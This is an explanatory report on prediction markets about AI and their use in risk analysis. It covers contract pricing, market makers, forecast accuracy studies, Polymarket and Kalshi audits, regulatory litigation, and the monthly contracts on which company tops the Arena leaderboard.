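# Prediction Markets on AI and Their Place in Risk Analysis

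## How prediction markets work and what risk analysis asks

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events, such as an election result or a product release. Each contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. The University of Iowa opened one of the first modern prediction markets for the 1988 American presidential election. Traders now also bet on which company's artificial intelligence (AI) model will lead a public ranking, on launch dates, and on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable human work) will arrive.

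In risk analysis, an organisation identifies events that could help or harm it, judges how likely and how serious each would be, and decides what to do. Governments and companies do this routinely, mostly without prediction markets. Prediction markets and risk analysis both involve estimating how likely uncertain events are, and economists have long proposed that officials and managers use market prices in their decisions.

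### The event contract

The basic instrument is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain AI laboratory releases its next flagship model to the general public by 31 December. The cheapest "yes" share on offer costs 40 cents, and the most anyone will pay for one is 34 cents. Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges, displays the midpoint of two such prices, here 37 cents, and tells its users to read it as a 37% chance, which is the event's implied probability.

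A trader who has followed the laboratory closely puts the chance at 55%. She buys 100 "yes" shares at 40 cents each, paying $40. If the laboratory releases the model in time, she receives $100, a profit of $60. If it misses the date, she loses her $40. If her estimate is right, she earns an average of 0.55 × $60 − 0.45 × $40 = $15 over many such bets, or 15 cents a share, which is the gap between her probability and the price. In general, a share that costs c and pays out with probability p earns p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c on average. *CS269I*, Roughgarden's lecture notes on incentives in computer science, gives the resulting trading rule: a trader buys "yes" shares when they cost less than p, buys "no" shares when they cost less than 1 − p, and sells the shares she holds when their prices rise above those levels.

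Every trade needs someone to take the other side. Polymarket creates one yes share and one no share when a yes order and a no order add up to $1, for example 40 cents for yes and 60 cents for no. Whoever holds the winning share at the end collects the dollar. A trader who thinks a release has only a 30% chance is glad to pay 60 cents for a no share, since he values it at 70 cents.

Her buying also moves the price. Suppose sellers have offered 100 shares at 40 cents, 200 at 45 and 500 at 56. She values the shares at 55 cents, so she buys the 300 offered at 40 and 45 cents and stops there. The best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is now 56. Polymarket displays the last traded price when this gap exceeds ten cents, so the implied probability it shows rises from 37% to 45%. If she then bids 54 cents for more shares, the midpoint becomes 55, her own estimate.

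In a standard model of prediction markets, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Each trader has wealth w, believes the probability is q, and bets to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, a cautious rule under which nobody stakes everything. At price p, she wants w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) "yes" shares, where a negative number means she wants "no" shares instead. The weighted average is the only price at which "yes" and "no" positions balance. If traders with $300 in total believe the probability is 55% and traders with $100 believe it is 30%, the price settles at (300 × 0.55 + 100 × 0.30) / 400, or about 49 cents. In this model, wealthier traders therefore have more influence on the price, which Polymarket describes as the market's belief in an outcome, whether or not they know more.

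### Why a price might gather knowledge

The argument for trusting such an average comes from the economics of ordinary goods. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy needs exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people hold. In his example, when somebody finds a new use for tin or a source of supply fails, the price rises and thousands of users economise on the metal without needing to know which happened.

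Advocates of prediction markets apply this reasoning to events. In the invented example, a cloud supplier may know that the laboratory has booked extra computing capacity for December, and a journalist may have heard that testing has run late. Neither could predict the release date well alone, but both can trade, and each trade moves the price to reflect what the trader knows. These informed traders make their profits from noise traders, who trade for fun, to hedge or by mistake.

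In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", according to Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in *Asterisk* (2026). A year later, in *The Promise of Prediction Markets*, Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues (2008) asked American regulators to stop treating small research markets as gambling. The 22 signatories, who did not include Kahneman, wanted a legal safe harbour for markets run by universities, government agencies and firms, with each person's deposits capped at perhaps $2,000 a year. They acknowledged that economists still disagreed about biases in the prices.

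Hayek's 1945 argument for prices rested on practical knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He conceded that for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts may be better placed than scattered individuals, although somebody has to choose the experts. Whether a company will ship a product by December depends partly on local knowledge of the kind he described. His argument gives much weaker support to a market price on whether machines will match human researchers within ten years, because that is mostly a matter of scientific judgement and few traders have private knowledge that bears on it.

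### Markets with money, markets without it, and forecasting sites

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets, where traders stake currency or its equivalent. Kalshi operates as an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Manifold is a play-money market whose users trade points with no cash value. Users also write the questions, which Polymarket and Kalshi do not allow, so Manifold can include obscure questions about AI that no commercial exchange would list. Its traders have less at stake, but those who care about a question may still try hard to get it right.

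Metaculus is a crowd-forecasting platform, not a market. Its users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a single forecast without any trading. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) lists it beside Polymarket and Kalshi, an easy mistake to make because all three publish percentages. On Metaculus, however, a rich participant can't move the forecast by placing large bets, and careless forecasters don't lose money.

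### Resolution and liquidity

Every contract ends in resolution, which is the decision, made under rules written in advance, about whether the event happened and who gets paid. In the invented example, suppose the laboratory opens its model to 200 selected customers on 20 December. Whether that counts as a release "to the general public" depends on the wording of the contract, and traders who did not read the rules closely may lose money even though they correctly expected the laboratory to release the model in some form.

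The exchanges decide outcomes in different ways. At Kalshi, according to Kota, an internal team checks the outcome against sources named beforehand in the contract, and a committee takes the ambiguous cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond. The outcome stands unless another person disputes it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. Holders of UMA's digital token vote on disputed proposals, which are about 1.5% of the total. In July 2025 they ruled "no" on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit by the end of June, in a contract with more than $237 million of trading. Many news outlets had called his outfit at a NATO summit a suit, but the contract required a "consensus of credible reporting". So an implied probability is, strictly, the chance that a contract will resolve yes, which can differ from the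 chance of the event as most people would understand it.

Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. The hypothetical market has very little. The trader spent $40 on her first 100 shares and $90 on the next 200, and this raised the displayed probability by eight points. In such a market, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a jump in the price reflects an important discovery or one person's whim.

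An exchange can also use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. The economist Robin Hanson devised the best-known formula for setting its prices. If traders hold y yes shares and n no shares, the price of yes is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where b sets how many shares it takes to move the price. With b at 100 and no shares yet sold, yes starts at 50 cents. The first 100 yes shares cost about $62 and raise the price to 73 cents. The operator can lose at most b × ln 2 dollars, here about $69, and in effect accepts that possible loss so that people can trade even when few others are trading.

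### Judging the forecasts

One outcome can hardly show that a price of 37% was wrong, because events with a 37% chance happen often. People who check forecasts therefore look at many at once. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

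An example shows why analysts use both calibration and the Brier score. Of 100 contracts, 40 pay out. One forecaster gives every contract 40%. Her calibration is perfect, but her Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by giving every contract 50%. Another forecaster gives 70% to 50 of the contracts, of which 35 pay out, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 pay out. His calibration is also perfect, but he scores 0.21 on the first half and 0.09 on the second, an average of 0.15. His score is better because he distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones.

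Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so they are an unreliable way to compare platforms that ask different questions. Schwarz, writing in Asterisk, could not properly compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus because too few of their questions overlapped.

### What risk analysts do

Risk analysts begin with what an organisation is trying to achieve. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for departments and public bodies, defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes both problems and opportunities. One event can therefore be a different risk for each organisation it affects. If the laboratory releases its model by 31 December, the release is a problem for a rival planning a January launch and an opportunity for a firm that wants to build on the model.

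Under the same guidance, which draws on ISO 31000, analysts state a risk as a cause, an event and its consequences. For example, a software company might have built its customer-service product on the laboratory's current model. The cause is dependence on a single supplier. The event is that the laboratory releases the new model and withdraws the old one, and the consequence is that the product stops working until engineers rebuild it. Writing down only "the product stops working" would leave out the cause, which managers can do something about.

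Once analysts have identified a risk, they estimate its likelihood and its impact. They may express likelihood as a word, a score or a percentage. For impact, the UK government tells them to rate the most severe credible consequence. Its project-delivery guidance illustrates a common way to combine the two estimates, a five-by-five grid in which a risk's rating is its likelihood score multiplied by its impact score. This method is crude because it gives a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) the same rating as an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1), though few managers would handle them alike.

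Each risk then gets an owner, a named person who plans the response and checks whether it works. The software company's risk owner could avoid the threat by moving the product to a model that the company runs itself, or treat it by testing a second supplier in advance. She could also transfer part of it through a contract that requires the laboratory to pay for disruption, or accept it. She should also set a trigger, an observable event or threshold that starts a planned response. The laboratory's announcement of a withdrawal date could be one. Monitoring continues for as long as the risk exists, because its likelihood and impact both change.

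Analysts keep all this in a risk register, which lists the likelihood, impact, owner, response and trigger for each of the organisation's risks. The UK government advises project managers to set aside money for risks by multiplying the cost of each risk by its probability, adding up the results and allowing a percentage for risks that nobody has thought of. If rebuilding the product would cost $200,000, a 37% chance adds $74,000 to the reserve and a 55% chance adds $110,000.

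Once the laboratory has withdrawn the old model, the company has an issue rather than a risk. The UK government defines an issue as "a relevant event that has happened, was not planned and requires management action". In practice, organisations often also call something an issue if it is certain to happen and needs a decision, and use "risk" only for what may or may not occur.

In scenario analysis, planners work out several plausible futures in detail and test their plans against each, usually without assigning probabilities to the futures. The software company might describe one year in which the laboratory withdraws the old model in January, and another in which a regulator blocks the new model and the old one stays in service until it is badly out of date. It would then ask which of its current plans would work in both. The UK government expects boards to combine scenario planning with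 horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, to notice emerging risks.

A market price estimates how likely one precisely worded event is. Risk analysts need that estimate, but they also have to work out what could happen, how much it would matter and what to do about it. Even the estimate may not fit their risk exactly. The invented contract pays out when the laboratory releases its new model, but the software company fears the withdrawal of the old one. Someone must also think of a risk before anyone can trade on it. Schwarz found in Asterisk that the big exchanges help people to monitor risks but not to detect them, because a story must already be large to attract enough traders. Hayek's users of tin could act sensibly without knowing why the metal had become scarce, but the company's risk owner cannot avoid or treat a threat until she knows its cause, which she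 cannot learn from a price of 37 cents.

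## What traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet on, and how accurate the prices are

Most of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, is bet on questions that few risk analysts would ask. Dan Schwarz calculated in a 2026 audit for Asterisk that sports bets make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, the dollars that change hands between traders. On Polymarket, he found that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80%. The exchanges' combined monthly volume later more than doubled between May and July 2026, to $53 billion, according to WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026), and much of the increase came from sports.

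### Schwarz's search for useful markets

To separate useful markets from gambling, Schwarz examined all the markets on Polymarket and Kalshi from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus a sample of older Kalshi markets for comparison. From about 194,000 markets, he removed categories he considered never useful, including sports, cryptocurrency, weather, entertainment, share prices and company earnings, which left 13,500. He then sorted these with his company's software, revising the criteria until the results satisfied him, and ended with 6,797 potentially useful markets, about 3.5% of the original total. Of these, 5,703 had resolved.

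He also left out election results, because polls and statistical forecasts already give good odds and few people would act differently on a 45% chance than on a 41% one. Another analyst could reasonably choose differently. Schwarz also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he runs FutureSearch, which provides AI forecasters. His essay ends by predicting that people will turn to the chatbot Claude for forecasts before the exchanges become useful to them.

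He sorted the markets by five kinds of benefit they might bring to people who do not trade.

| Benefit | Example of a question | Markets | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | Will Pakistan strike India by Friday? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
| Interpreting news | Will the US enter a recession this year? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Planning around policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
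| Holding leaders to their claims | Will Donald Trump carry out a threatened strike? | 184 | $173 million |
| Producing new information | Which laboratory will have the best AI model? | Some dozens on AI | $25 million on AI |

Schwarz thought that only risk monitoring had both willing traders and readers who could use the prices. Its typical market drew $82,000, and 199 of its markets tracked armed conflicts with questions that settled daily or weekly. Energy traders and shipping companies could use these during the 2026 war with Iran. In the other categories, the trading totals make the markets look more useful than they were. Interest-rate questions took 85% of the money in the news category, although futures markets and professional economists already forecast interest rates. Three questions, on a government shutdown, a nominee to chair the Federal Reserve and the TikTok ban, drew nearly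 half of the money in the policy category. Two-thirds of the volume in the accountability category was speculation about the Epstein files. Schwarz found the 196 markets on tariffs valuable because businesses could act on them, but he considered the AI markets too poor to guide anyone's choice of supplier or regulation.

Useful questions can attract little money when few people enjoy betting on them, as Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets show. When the exchange opened in July 2021, it listed weekly questions on case numbers and vaccine uptake, as experts had recommended, and they attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that Germany would record more than 35,000 cases in the week ending 28 December, and the contract resolved yes. Schwarz found no hospital system or disease agency that adopted the prices.

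### Whether more trading makes prices better

The founders of Polymarket and Kalshi present the exchanges' size as a reason to trust their prices. Schwarz tested this by recording each market's price 7, 30 and 90 days before it settled, then measuring the accuracy of those prices by Brier score and calibration. He compared similar markets on the same platform so that differences in how hard they were to predict would matter less.

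Markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, were more accurate when they had more trading. He found no statistically significant relationship among shorter ones. He suggested that the busiest short-term markets might attract people who know little about the subject, or that a few large bettors might account for most of the volume. The useful markets as a group improved until early 2025 and have not improved since. Their monthly volume has fallen from a peak of $534 million around the 2024 election to about $466 million.

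Volume is also an unreliable measure because some of it may be fake. In wash trading, one person or a colluding group buys and sells the same contracts among their own accounts, which raises the recorded volume without anyone taking a real position. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for it in every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. They scored each account on how consistently it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted each score towards those of the account's trading partners until the scores settled. Honest market makers also close positions quickly, but their scores fall because they trade with all sorts of people, whereas wash traders trade mostly with one another and keep high scores.

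The method flagged nearly 25% of Polymarket's historical volume as likely wash trading. The estimated share peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% in October 2025. By category, the estimated share was 45% for sports, 17% for elections and 3% for cryptocurrency. Nobody can confirm these estimates, because no independent record identifies which trades were fake. Earlier evidence also points to wash trading. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs attributed about a third of the volume on that year's presidential market to it.

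Polymarket users had reasons to wash trade. The exchange charged no fees during the period and did not verify identities, and many users expected it to give a new digital token to its most active traders. One of the researchers, Yash Kanoria, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. Heavy volume may therefore be a poor sign of a large, well-informed crowd. Schwarz does not describe removing wash trades, which may have made his comparison of volume with accuracy less reliable.

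### How closely prices match outcomes

Academic studies of the two exchanges have found that a higher price generally means a more likely event, but traders misprice some contracts in a consistent direction. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and compared prices from the last ten days before closing with the outcomes. Prices were fairly good predictors and became more accurate as closing approached.

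Cheap contracts were the main exception. People who bought at under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. If buyers at 5 cents lost 60%, then, ignoring fees, those contracts paid out about 2% of the time, and an analyst who read the price as a 5% chance would overestimate the risk by a factor of two and a half. This is a problem for risk analysis, because many of the events that matter most are unlikely. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities, and found some signs that the bias was shrinking.

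The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets between November 2022 and March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, although the margin of error included zero. Weighting every contract equally reduced the loss to 6.3%. Grouping related contracts by event, such as all the candidates in one presidential election, and weighting every event equally turned the loss into a 4.1% gain. Long shots did worst in events with many contracts and in events that drew the most long-shot money. Both new and experienced traders lost money on long shots.

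For technology contracts, which made up about 1% of the money spent, the result depended on the weighting. The researchers also excluded buyers who traded with very few partners, a possible sign of wash trading, and this removed only 3.9% of the money. A wash trader who spread trades evenly over ten wallets would have passed that screen, so the data probably still include some fake trades.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration by subject across 353 million trades on both exchanges. For each kind of market, Le fitted the equation

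logit(q) = a + b × logit(p),

where p is the price, q is how often the event actually happened, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Prices are perfectly calibrated when a is 0 and b is 1. With a near 0, a b above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, and a b below 1 means that they are too extreme.

Political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50% at almost every stage. Between two days and a month before closing, b was 1.83. Raising the odds at a price of 70 cents (0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33) to that power gives about 4.7, or a probability of roughly 83%. Short-term weather prices were too far from 50%. Events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather markets.

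In Kalshi's political markets, large trades went with prices that were even more compressed towards 50%, although such trades might be expected to carry better information. This pattern did not hold reliably on Polymarket, and Le estimated that roughly half of the variation in b was statistical noise. Compression also grew with the time left until closing, which is a problem for long-range questions such as when AGI will arrive. Le grouped technology launches with celebrity and meme markets in a leftover category and did not estimate a separate correction for them, so analysts have no established way to adjust the price of a contract on an AI release.

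### The elections of 2026

On the day of the American midterm elections in November 2026, Kalshi's traders put the chance of a Democratic Senate at 75%, and Democrats won both chambers. Kalshi then announced that its favourites had won or were leading in 479 of 487 races, or 98%, according to HeadTopics' *Kalshi Prediction Markets Dominate 2026 Election Forecasting Accuracy* (2026). Polymarket claimed a rate of 98.4%.

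Those percentages are weak evidence of good forecasting. Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out in UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts* that many races had an obvious winner before anyone voted. Counting correct favourites also ignores the probabilities, so a winner priced at 51% is scored the same as one priced at 99%.

Close races are more informative about how accurate the prices are. *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?* (Jaime, 2026) lists Polymarket's prices for eight Senate contests, all of which Democrats won.

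| Senate race | Polymarket's price for the winner |
|---|---|
| Georgia | 95% |
| Michigan | 70% |
| Ohio | 70% |
| Texas | 67% |
| Maine | 65% |
| Kansas | 61.5% |
| Iowa (taken as 100% minus the loser's 59%) | 41% |
| South Carolina | 32% |

The favourite won six of the eight races, and the prices implied that five or six favourites would win. The Brier score was about 0.17, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. So the misses in Iowa and South Carolina do not by themselves show that traders misjudged the odds. But the prices also implied only about five Democratic wins, and Democrats won all eight. A national swing probably moved all these races together, so they are closer to one independent test than to eight.

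The prices were less helpful earlier in the year. In Kansas, traders gave the Republican, Roger Marshall, at least an 80% chance for most of 2026 and switched to the eventual winner only on 30 October, as Blaze Media's *As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming* (2026) recounted. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign the markets did no better than election forecasts based on polls and other indicators. They did better near the end, when the polls were out of date.

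Ohio shows why it is hard to rank the two methods. On Kalshi, the Democrat Sherrod Brown's probability of winning rose from 51.1% on 10 September to 70.3% on 1 November, while the forecast from Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company, never put him above 57% in that period. Brown won, but one result cannot establish which probability was better. Decision Desk HQ also uses market prices as an input, so the two were not independent. Traders had also picked the wrong favourites earlier in 2026, in Brazil's election and in primaries in Los Angeles and Wisconsin.

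### Why the markets need speculators

An informed trader can profit only if somebody takes the other side of the bet. If all traders were well informed and knew that the others were too, they would treat an offer to sell at 40 cents as evidence that the share was worth less, and nobody would buy it. Noise traders solve this problem because their bets let a well-informed person expect to find a mistaken price with enough money behind it to repay her work.

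The sums bet are often small. In the Kalshi sample that Bürgi and colleagues studied, half of the contracts attracted less than about $9,000 in total, counting both sides. An epidemiologist who knew in December 2021 that German cases were about to surge could have bought shares for 3 cents that were worth far more. But if only 1,000 shares were on offer at that price, she could have gained at most $970, and she would have had to build her model of the epidemic first.

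Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Informed trading moved prices more in "single-name" markets, which concern one subject such as a company, than in broad ones. Market makers, who offer to buy and sell all day, lose money to better-informed traders and would normally protect themselves in single-name markets with a much wider gap between their buying and selling prices. On Kalshi the gap was only modestly wider than in broad markets, yet market makers earned twice as much per contract. Other traders consistently bought too much "yes" in markets that mostly settled "no", and their losses covered what the market makers lost to informed traders.

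The same speculation can make the forecasts less accurate. People who overpay for exciting outcomes push up the price of unlikely events, and informed traders may not bet enough to bring it back down. Exchanges also have a commercial reason to list whatever draws bets. Schwarz noted Hanson's remark that a random, unpredictable president has been very good for the industry, and the policy markets are full of bets on Trump's decisions. Heavy betting also leads to gambling addiction and gives insiders more people to profit from. If speculation supplies the money, even important questions will have inaccurate prices when they don't interest speculators.

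### Paying traders to forecast dull questions

A sponsor can take the place of the noise traders by agreeing to lose money. Hanson's automated market maker makes this practical because it limits the loss in advance. Its formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, also works for questions with more than two answers. Suppose a question has n possible answers and traders hold q₁ shares of the first, q₂ of the second, and so on. The program keeps track of a cost function,

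C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

and charges each trader the increase in C that her purchase causes. The price of answer i is the rate at which C rises as she buys more of it:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

These prices always add up to $1. As in the yes-or-no version, a larger b makes them harder to move.

The cost function limits the sponsor's loss to b × ln(n). Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C equals b × ln(n). If answer i turns out to be correct, the sponsor pays out qᵢ dollars and has collected C − b × ln(n), so its loss is b × ln(n) − (C − qᵢ). C is always larger than qᵢ because the sum inside the logarithm includes e^(qᵢ/b) along with other positive terms.

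Suppose a foundation wants to know when the European Union will first fine an AI laboratory under its AI Act. It offers four answers: 2027, 2028, 2029, and later or never. It sets the liquidity parameter b at 10,000, so each answer starts at 25 cents and the foundation can lose at most 10,000 × ln(4), or $13,863. A lawyer who has studied the regulator's staffing puts the chance of 2028 at 40%. She buys 6,931 shares of that answer for $2,231, which raises its price to 40 cents and lowers the other three to 20 cents each. If the first fine comes in 2028, she gains $4,700; otherwise, she loses her $2,231. By her estimate, her expected profit is 0.4 × $4,700 − 0.6 × $2,231, or about $541, even if nobody else trades.

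In general, a trader who moves the price of the correct answer from p to p′ earns b × ln(p′/p). The market maker is therefore a scoring rule. It rewards each trader for how much she improved the forecast, and she does best on average by moving the price to her honest estimate. If a second trader then raises the price of 2028 from 40 to 70 cents and is right, he earns $5,596. The foundation pays the two traders $10,296 in total, or b × ln(0.7/0.25), the same amount it would have paid one trader for moving the price from 25 to 70 cents.

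The sponsor still has to choose b sensibly. With b at 1,000, the lawyer's research would earn her an average of $54, and she would probably not bother. The starting prices matter too, because if everyone already knows that 2027 is unlikely, the first person to sell it makes money without adding any information. The foundation can avoid this by starting from its own best estimate, but its maximum loss then becomes b × ln(1/p), where p is the lowest starting price. If that price is 5 cents, the limit rises to about $30,000.

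The essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes a much larger version of this idea, with 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket and $1 million of liquidity behind each. Its author, whose organisation Sentinel searches news and social media for signs of large catastrophes, believes that such prices would discipline both people who dismiss AI progress and people who exaggerate it. Funders could also tie money to the forecasts. They could promise $100 million for defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks causing over $1 billion in damage, for example, and release it when a trusted forecast reaches a chosen level, before any such attack happens.

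The proposed sum would be enough to pay for serious research. If a sponsor accepted a maximum loss of $1 million on a yes-or-no question under Hanson's rule, b would be about 1.44 million. A trader who knew the right probability was 55% when the price was 40 cents could expect to earn around $66,000. The figures would differ on Polymarket, which does not use Hanson's formula, so a sponsor would have to post standing offers. According to the essay, the plan is not the best use of $100 million, and it would be better to fund particular forecasting organisations for less. The essay also warns that sponsors might use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions or choosing forecasters who already agree with them. Subsidies also would not solve the problem that AI is changing rapidly and may be hard to forecast more than a short time ahead.

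### Gambling or derivatives

American courts are now deciding who may regulate these exchanges. Kalshi, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) licenses, argues that its contracts are swaps, a type of financial derivative over which the CFTC has exclusive authority. State governments argue that a bet on a football game is gambling even if Kalshi calls it a swap, so the company needs a state licence and must follow state rules, such as those on minimum age.

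National Law Review's *Prediction Markets Overview* explains that the federal definition of a swap is broad enough to include contracts on events with a potential economic consequence. But federal law also allows the CFTC to prohibit contracts that involve "gaming", a word that the agency's regulation does not define. Exchanges generally list new contracts by certifying for themselves that they comply, so a contract can trade without CFTC approval.

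Federal appeals courts have split over Kalshi's disputes with the states. In April 2026 the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). Kalshi has since lost in the Ninth Circuit over Nevada, in the Sixth over Ohio and Tennessee, and on 17 November in the Fourth over Maryland (Blaze Media, 2026, *Kalshi loses another circuit ruling*). On 1 December the full Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider its panel's decision (Perera, 2026, *6th Circ. Leaves Ohio, Tenn. Win Against Kalshi Intact*).

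CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws* describes a three-way split among the judges. Roger Gregory held that even if the contracts were swaps, Congress had not clearly taken away the states' power over sports gambling. Stephanie Thacker held that sports contracts were not swaps. The third judge dissented and thought they were swaps.

The Supreme Court will probably have to settle the question. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) reports that three petitions were pending there on 9 November. *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Ohio, 38 other states and the National Football League have asked the justices to hear New Jersey's case.

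The CFTC has directed exchanges to keep their markets accessible despite court orders to block offerings in certain states (Keely, 2026, *CFTC Access Guidance Escalates Prediction Market Battle*). It has also sued 12 states to defend its authority, and Utah has brought 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its two founders, according to UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi platform*. In New York, Kalshi agreed to bar people under 21 from sports contracts while its case continues.

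These lawsuits mainly concern sports, and the release date of an AI model has more obvious commercial consequences than a football result. A loss for Kalshi could still hurt its AI markets, because the exchange depends on sports betting for most of its activity. A bill that the Senate has approved would affect risk analysts more directly. It would forbid CFTC-registered exchanges to offer contracts on war, terrorism or assassination, or on outcomes that could reasonably be expected to depend on a person's death. The ban would remove the conflict markets, which Schwarz considered among the most useful on either exchange, and might also cover contracts on AI accidents that kill people.

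## The monthly markets on which company has the best AI model

Every month, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet on which company will have the best AI model when the month ends. This is the most heavily traded recurring question about AI, with about $200 million of volume on Polymarket alone between August 2025 and October 2026. In these contracts, "best" means first place, at a set hour, on Arena, a website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. This rule makes the question easy to settle, but someone who sees Google at 97% may think traders are answering a much broader question.

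### What the contracts pay on

Both exchanges use Arena's text leaderboard (called Chatbot Arena or LMArena in older contracts) with style control switched off. Style control adjusts scores for the effect of an answer's length and formatting on voters. Without it, a model can score higher by giving long, neatly formatted answers.

Polymarket's contracts are on companies, while Kalshi's are on individual models. On Polymarket, a Google share pays $1 if any eligible Google model ranks first at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month. Under *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's official contract terms, a share in one version of Anthropic's Claude pays only if that version ranks first at 10 a.m. A trader can therefore correctly predict that Anthropic will lead and still lose money because a different Claude model ranked first. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) warns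 that adding up the prices of Kalshi's Claude contracts doesn't give Anthropic's chance of leading, because Kalshi may not have listed the Claude model that wins.

Ties matter because the leading scores are close together. Kalshi uses a column called Rank (UB), which is one plus the number of models that are clearly better. A model is clearly better if the bottom of its margin of error is above the top of the other model's. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's table for 5–11 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,525, plus or minus 9, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,507, plus or minus 8. The bottom of Argon's range was 1,516 and the top of Opus's was 1,515, so Argon had first place to itself by one point. (The contracts may settle on slightly different scores, probably because the published table has style control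 on.)

If two models share first place, Kalshi breaks the tie by higher score, then by more votes, then by earlier release date. Polymarket's rules for January 2026, which Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* reproduces, went by the highest score and broke ties by the alphabetical order of the companies' names. If Google's Argon, with 4,892 votes, had tied on score with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, with 14,694, Kalshi would have paid holders of the Meta model, and Polymarket would have paid holders of Google because G comes before M.

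Polymarket has since made ties less likely to be settled alphabetically. Its newer rules, in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, go by rank, then by unrounded score, and only then by name. Polymarket's weekly markets switched from score to rank between 17 April and 8 May 2026, according to the rules in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* and *Best AI model on May 8*. The monthly results therefore aren't all decided by exactly the same rules, although the difference would matter only in a close month.

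### How Arena ranks models, and what critics object to

Arena began in 2023 as a project by two doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025) describes how it works. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the answer she prefers. Arena then reveals the names. It discards votes that people cast after learning the names.

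Arena turns the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Arena calculates the scores that best fit all the votes. Argon's 18-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 means that voters would prefer Argon about 52.6% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 16th place, was 37 points behind Argon, which would beat it only about 55% of the time. A contract on first place pays $1 however small the lead is.

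Critics say that these votes measure what people like, which may not reflect what a model can do. IT之家 attaches this caution to its weekly tables. A visitor who asks for a legal summary may be unable to tell which answer is correct, so she may choose the one that reads better. The winning model may be the best at pleasing people in short conversations but ordinary at checking a contract.

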